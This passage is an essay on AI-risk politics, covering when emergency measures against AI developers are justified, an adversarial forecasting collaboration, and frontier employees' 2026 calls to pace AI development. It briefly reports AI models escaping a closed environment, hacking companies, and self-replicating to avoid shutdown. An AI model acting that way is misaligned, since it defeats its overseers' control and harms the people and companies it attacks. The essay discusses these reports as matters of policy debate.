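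Opponents can also use the same argument. If Marc Andreessen is right that slowing AI costs lives, he could claim the same right to break the rules against people who want to slow it. A campaigner might answer that only she has that right, because her forecast is correct and his is not. He would say the same, and nobody could settle which of them is right before they act. A principle that lets the person with the correct forecast break the rules will, in practice, let everyone who is confident break them. Both sides then get the outcome in the game where each scores 1.

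Persuasion may work faster than it seems to, and force may work more slowly. The Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws within weeks of most people noticing it. California enacted SB 53 a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A coalition can also prevail lawfully without changing its opponents' minds, by winning a lawsuit or an election. Extraordinary measures have worked more slowly than their users may have hoped. For example, a federal judge soon temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic.

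Someone who expects superintelligence very soon has the most reason to resist this objection. She could fairly say that politics has moved too slowly, even if quickly by its own standards, because SB 53 passed without mandatory audits. But she would still need a faster method that works, and it is hard to see what that would be. Several companies in more than one country are building advanced AI, so crushing one opponent would not stop the others.

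**Breaking norms also affects later politics.** If a coalition uses emergency powers to shut out its opponents and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the powers remain, and the other side may gain them at the next election. Someone who fears that a few people will use AI to dominate everyone else should be especially reluctant to create offices that can silence critics.

Achieving the remedy may require restraint toward opponents. The worldwide halt that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants would require governments and companies that now oppose one to sign an agreement, accept inspections and believe that the others were complying. Such an agreement is harder to get from people one has just tried to drive out of public life.

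### When a threat does warrant emergency action

The objections don't show that ordinary restraint must always hold. Nobody expects a state under ballistic missile attack to finish a public consultation before responding. The reply to the objections is that AI could produce a similar danger, and that people who rule out emergency action in advance will act too late.

Rita Floyd, who studies the ethics of security, has tried to say when emergency measures are justified, by adapting the long tradition of thought about just wars. In a summary of her theory, Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, gives five conditions for starting them:

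- There is a real threat to survival, with a sufficiently high probability.
- What the measures protect deserves protection, because it serves basic human needs.
- The people taking the measures sincerely intend to protect it.
- The expected good outweighs the expected harm.
- The measures have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

When people carry out the measures, they should also address only the threat, do as little harm as possible and respect certain human rights. Once the threat has gone, those responsible must end the measures at once and should ideally announce that they have.

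Floyd allows groups other than governments to take emergency action, including civil disobedience and sabotage, when a state fails in its duty to protect people. An activist who thinks governments are ignoring the danger of AI might try to use her theory to defend an attack like the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. The attack would fail her last condition for starting emergency action, if not an earlier one, because harming one executive would not stop his company, let alone its competitors, and campaigning has much better prospects. Pause AI's condemnation of the attack suggests that even people who want AI development to stop recognize this.

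The criminologist Ian Loader objects in the same symposium that nobody will apply the tests when it matters. People who declare emergencies say there is no time to apply them, and Floyd admits that some of her conditions take a lot of work to assess. They also often deny that they are doing anything exceptional. This is a serious problem, but it mostly concerns applying the tests during a crisis, so legislators could decide beforehand what evidence would trigger emergency powers over AI, who would judge it and when the powers would lapse.

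Floyd's later *When Is Securitization Morally Required?* distinguishes when emergency action is permissible from when it is a duty. It is permissible when the evidence suggests it is the best option, but it becomes a duty only after less harmful options have failed at least once, because trying them is usually the best way to find out whether they work. Incoming missiles are an exception, since the target already knows diplomacy would come too late.

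Applied to AI, these conditions suggest what evidence each premise needs.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would help show it |
|---|---|
| The threat is real and close | Tests or incidents that experts from rival camps accept, such as a model repeatedly evading its developers' control |
| These people are causing it | Signs that the danger would fall if they stopped, instead of passing to another developer |
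| Ordinary measures are not enough | Binding rules that governments enforced and that still failed, or proof that there is no time to try them |
| The emergency measure would work | A way to stop the dangerous activity everywhere it is happening |

Even if all this evidence came in, it would justify action against the dangerous activity and the people carrying it out. A government could close a data centre or ban a training run and still let the company's supporters protest, vote and go to court. Opponents' arguments might delay the measure, but the missile case doesn't show that a state under attack must also silence people who voted against buying the defences. The genocidal candidate differs because the catastrophe is his goal, and hardly anyone in AI politics has such a goal. The closest are the post-humanists who could accept a future without people, but holding that opinion is not the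 same as acting on it.

The condition about ordinary measures is far from met in the United States. The ordinary measures Floyd has in mind are concrete rules already in force, and most American rules aimed at catastrophic risk, such as New York's RAISE Act, are new or haven't taken effect. Someone who thinks there is no time to see whether such laws work is making the missile argument, and needs evidence as clear as a missile on radar.

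## What keeps opposing camps in conversation

Rival camps rarely agree beforehand on what evidence about AI would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to try to do so through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on a study.

### Looking for the source of a disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which eleven people worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven sceptics read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The worried participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Coefficient Giving, which paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. The median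 sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median worried participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
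| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

At the end, the worried group still thought catastrophe was more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did, and many participants did not credit the project's arguments for the changes in opinion that did occur. The groups agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

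The two groups approached those questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group had in mind the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they trusted arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. Readers of the institute's summary disagreed about that last difference. One commented that sceptics can rely on precedent, while anyone who predicts a break with it needs a longer argument. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them.

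The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would shift their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the median pair. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that these beliefs depend on social ties as well as arguments.

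The collaboration did better at helping people understand each other. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, though one reader noticed that the sceptics left out the first point on the worried group's list, that survival requires many things to go right. People who can state their opponents' reasons have less need to blame disagreement on greed, which is where the devil shift begins. But the institute's summary includes no measure of whether participants came to think better of each other's motives.

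The project took 22 people a lot of work, and its result would disappoint a legislator who hoped experts would agree before she had to vote. If a rule is worth having only when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 percent, the two groups would have disagreed about it both before and after the project. The study later appeared in a journal as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

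The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a closed environment and hacked another company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. That is much closer to a demonstration than anything the participants had seen in 2023. Asking the same 22 people again would be an easy way to find out whether the sceptics had predicted their own reactions correctly.

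### Writing down what both sides accept

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on normal technology, and Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then rapidly surpasses people. The *AI 2027* group debated Narayanan and Kapoor in public and thanked them for the effort, but *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply, called the main disagreement "paradigmatic". In September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in part of their guide on AI as Normal Technology why a "middle ground" was hard to find.

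Two months later the two sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It came out of a workshop at which members of both groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, who belonged to neither group, wrote the first draft from conversations with the others, who then rewrote it until it represented their views.

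The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor kept their different forecasts but agreed on what would follow if either were right. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, only faster and more cheaply, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Both sides accepted that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed such systems within ten years.

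The article is most useful for showing that neither a record benchmark score nor a failure at a simple task is strong evidence for either side. Both sides thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor said that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and they had already written that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself recursively, with each system helping to build a better one. AI companies say this has started, but whether it counts as recursive self-improvement depends on how much people still contribute. The two sides are working together on measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict.

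Among their eleven points of agreement, both sides want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more expertise in government, and a rule against letting autonomous AI control critical systems. They also want governments to watch for rapid AI advances that a company keeps secret. A legislator can therefore support audits without deciding whose forecast is right.

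The writers gave up little by signing, however, because none of them had to comply with an audit or pay for one. California had enacted SB 53 that autumn after its supporters dropped mandatory audits, and agreement among a few researchers could not restore them. The writers still disagreed about how much the shared measures would achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that ordinary means of control would help manage AI. The *AI 2027* team expected those means to fail once systems became superhuman, so they saw the shared measures as only a first step.

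### People with a foot in both camps

Kapoor and Narayanan became known for exposing harmful AI products, so readers who distrust talk of superintelligence had reason to listen when the two signed a joint text with the *AI 2027* team. Bristow and colleagues recommend that more people act as "surprising validators" by saying publicly when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own.

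Some members of the present-harms and catastrophic-risk camps have questioned their own side. Some present-harms researchers have acknowledged that not all the excitement about AI is snake oil. Some in the catastrophic-risk camp have criticised colleagues for dismissing harms short of extinction, or have asked them to stop quoting "p(doom)", their personal odds of catastrophe. Such remarks can counter what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people keep quiet because each believes that nobody else in the group has doubts. When one person speaks up, others with doubts learn that they are not alone.

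Bristow and colleagues also recommend care with labels:

- "Near-term" can make the people who study bias sound short-sighted, although bias will be around for a long time.
- "Long-term" flatters those who use it, and loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade.
- "Ethics" is misleading as the name of one camp because longtermism is itself a position in ethics.
- "Safety" is misleading if it means only preventing extinction, since a person whom the police wrongly arrest because of a biased system isn't safe either.

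Some writers borrow a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls to help critics be more exact. People can share the concept of AI safety while rejecting a particular conception of it, such as one that gives AGI a grand role in human history. A critic who accepts the TESCREAL argument about the movement's origins can still work on AI safety. These writers would also like governments and other institutions to assign different harms to different teams, so that work can start before anyone settles which harms should take priority.

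Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and do not test whether validators change anyone's mind. A researcher could test this by showing people the same statement and telling some it came from an ally and others it came from an opponent.

A validator risks her standing among the allies whose trust makes her useful. The paper itself may reflect this risk. Because the topic was too sensitive, it left out some of its references and the names of people who had commented on drafts. Talisse's advice to spend time alone thinking about politics avoids the risk, but nobody else learns what the person concluded.

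### A letter that competitors could sign

Employees of competing AI companies spread that risk by signing together. In a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, about 1,200 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Encode among the groups that helped organise the letter. OpenAI had subpoenaed the private messages of Encode's lawyer in 2025.

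The open letter's wording allowed people to sign without sharing one view of the danger. Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the drafters asked for preparations rather than a slowdown, replaced "pause" with "pacing", and did not spell out the threat of extinction. In comments published with the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not sprawl.

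The letter also addressed each company's fear that it would lose ground if it slowed down and the others did not. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because a public list would help establish "common knowledge", so that each company knows that the others see the need and that they know it does too. Gold reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment.

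On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when trying to learn about dangerous AI from the available models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now the models could teach researchers a great deal. He gave two reasons for urgency. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

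1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised to match the first step, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Neither had endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei wanted the government to exempt companies from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they could coordinate. Altman replied that they did not need to wait for an exemption or a law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted on room for open models. David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

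Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Later that month, though, the White House accord endorsed outside auditors, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

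In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) adds that the company will try waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones.

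Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected in September that Anthropic had committed only to being watched, and that any real slowing depended on others. The delay partly answers this objection if it happened as Amodei describes, but only Anthropic knows its original schedule. His essay reports no agreement among companies to limit progress, which was the part of the plan that needed rivals to do more than express support.

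### Who the agreement leaves out

Everyone who signed the July letter worked for a frontier AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, even if its leaders mean well. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing that the company already does. He prefers the approach of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce existing law much more aggressively.

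Amodei's antitrust exemption strengthens this objection, because the law against such agreements protects customers and smaller competitors, who would not be part of the talks. On the other hand, employees see dangerous behaviour in new models before anyone else, and the signatories asked a government to act. In November Amodei also argued that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with AI laws should not shield companies from lawsuits. Both policies would leave outsiders some power over the result.

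Trade unions and the communities that DAIR wants researchers to start from also had no part in the two smaller projects. The institute found its worried experts through the network of the camp's main funder, and two groups of forecasters wrote the joint article. Bristow and colleagues recommend democratic processes such as citizens' assemblies on AI, although OpenAI funded one of their examples.

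### From a shared phrase to a rule

State legislators of both parties once agreed that AI needed regulating, then split over formal rules. Agreement on "embedded evaluators" could break down in the same way. Karpf asks who would pay them. If the company does, he expects it to capture them, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the company. He adds that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model have influence only because a government backs them.

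Anthropic has offered some protection against this. Infobae reports that evaluators may publish without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company may remove sensitive information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Amodei has asked governments to require his competitors to give evaluators such access, so he and Karpf are closer on the need for a mandate than Karpf's essay suggests, though they still disagree strongly about who should write it.

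Alliances also shift when the debate turns to specific rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei that states must keep their power over the most advanced models. But he sees room for federal preemption on content labels, deepfakes and child safety, the subjects on which Blackburn and the child-safety groups fought hardest to protect state laws. He also disagrees with Amodei about the goal. Amodei considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", while Mowshowitz calls even the standard Anthropic holds up to the industry "woefully inadequate". They can share the term "pacing" as long as it doesn't specify a speed.

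### Whether civility favours the winner

Companies keep building while opponents talk, so the side that is getting its way loses very little by being patient. Patience is a greater sacrifice for a researcher who lost her job for raising concerns and whose main remaining tool is public criticism. Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that some people reject building bridges between the camps altogether. They believe these people are a minority but give no count. Some present-harms researchers will work with the other camp only if it admits that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the fear is justified.

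That condition is about substance, so an interlocutor can be harsh and still meet it. Karpf's essay is scathing about Anthropic, but he gives his reasons and says what he thinks is missing, which is government enforcement. Amodei could answer him on that point. None of the people who worked together on forecasts or articles had to stop campaigning for the laws they wanted.

The greater danger is that conversation becomes a reason to delay a decision. A company that dislikes binding audits can point to the White House accord and ask its critics to give voluntary audits time. The critics can read what the auditors publish and still lobby for a law that makes audits binding.
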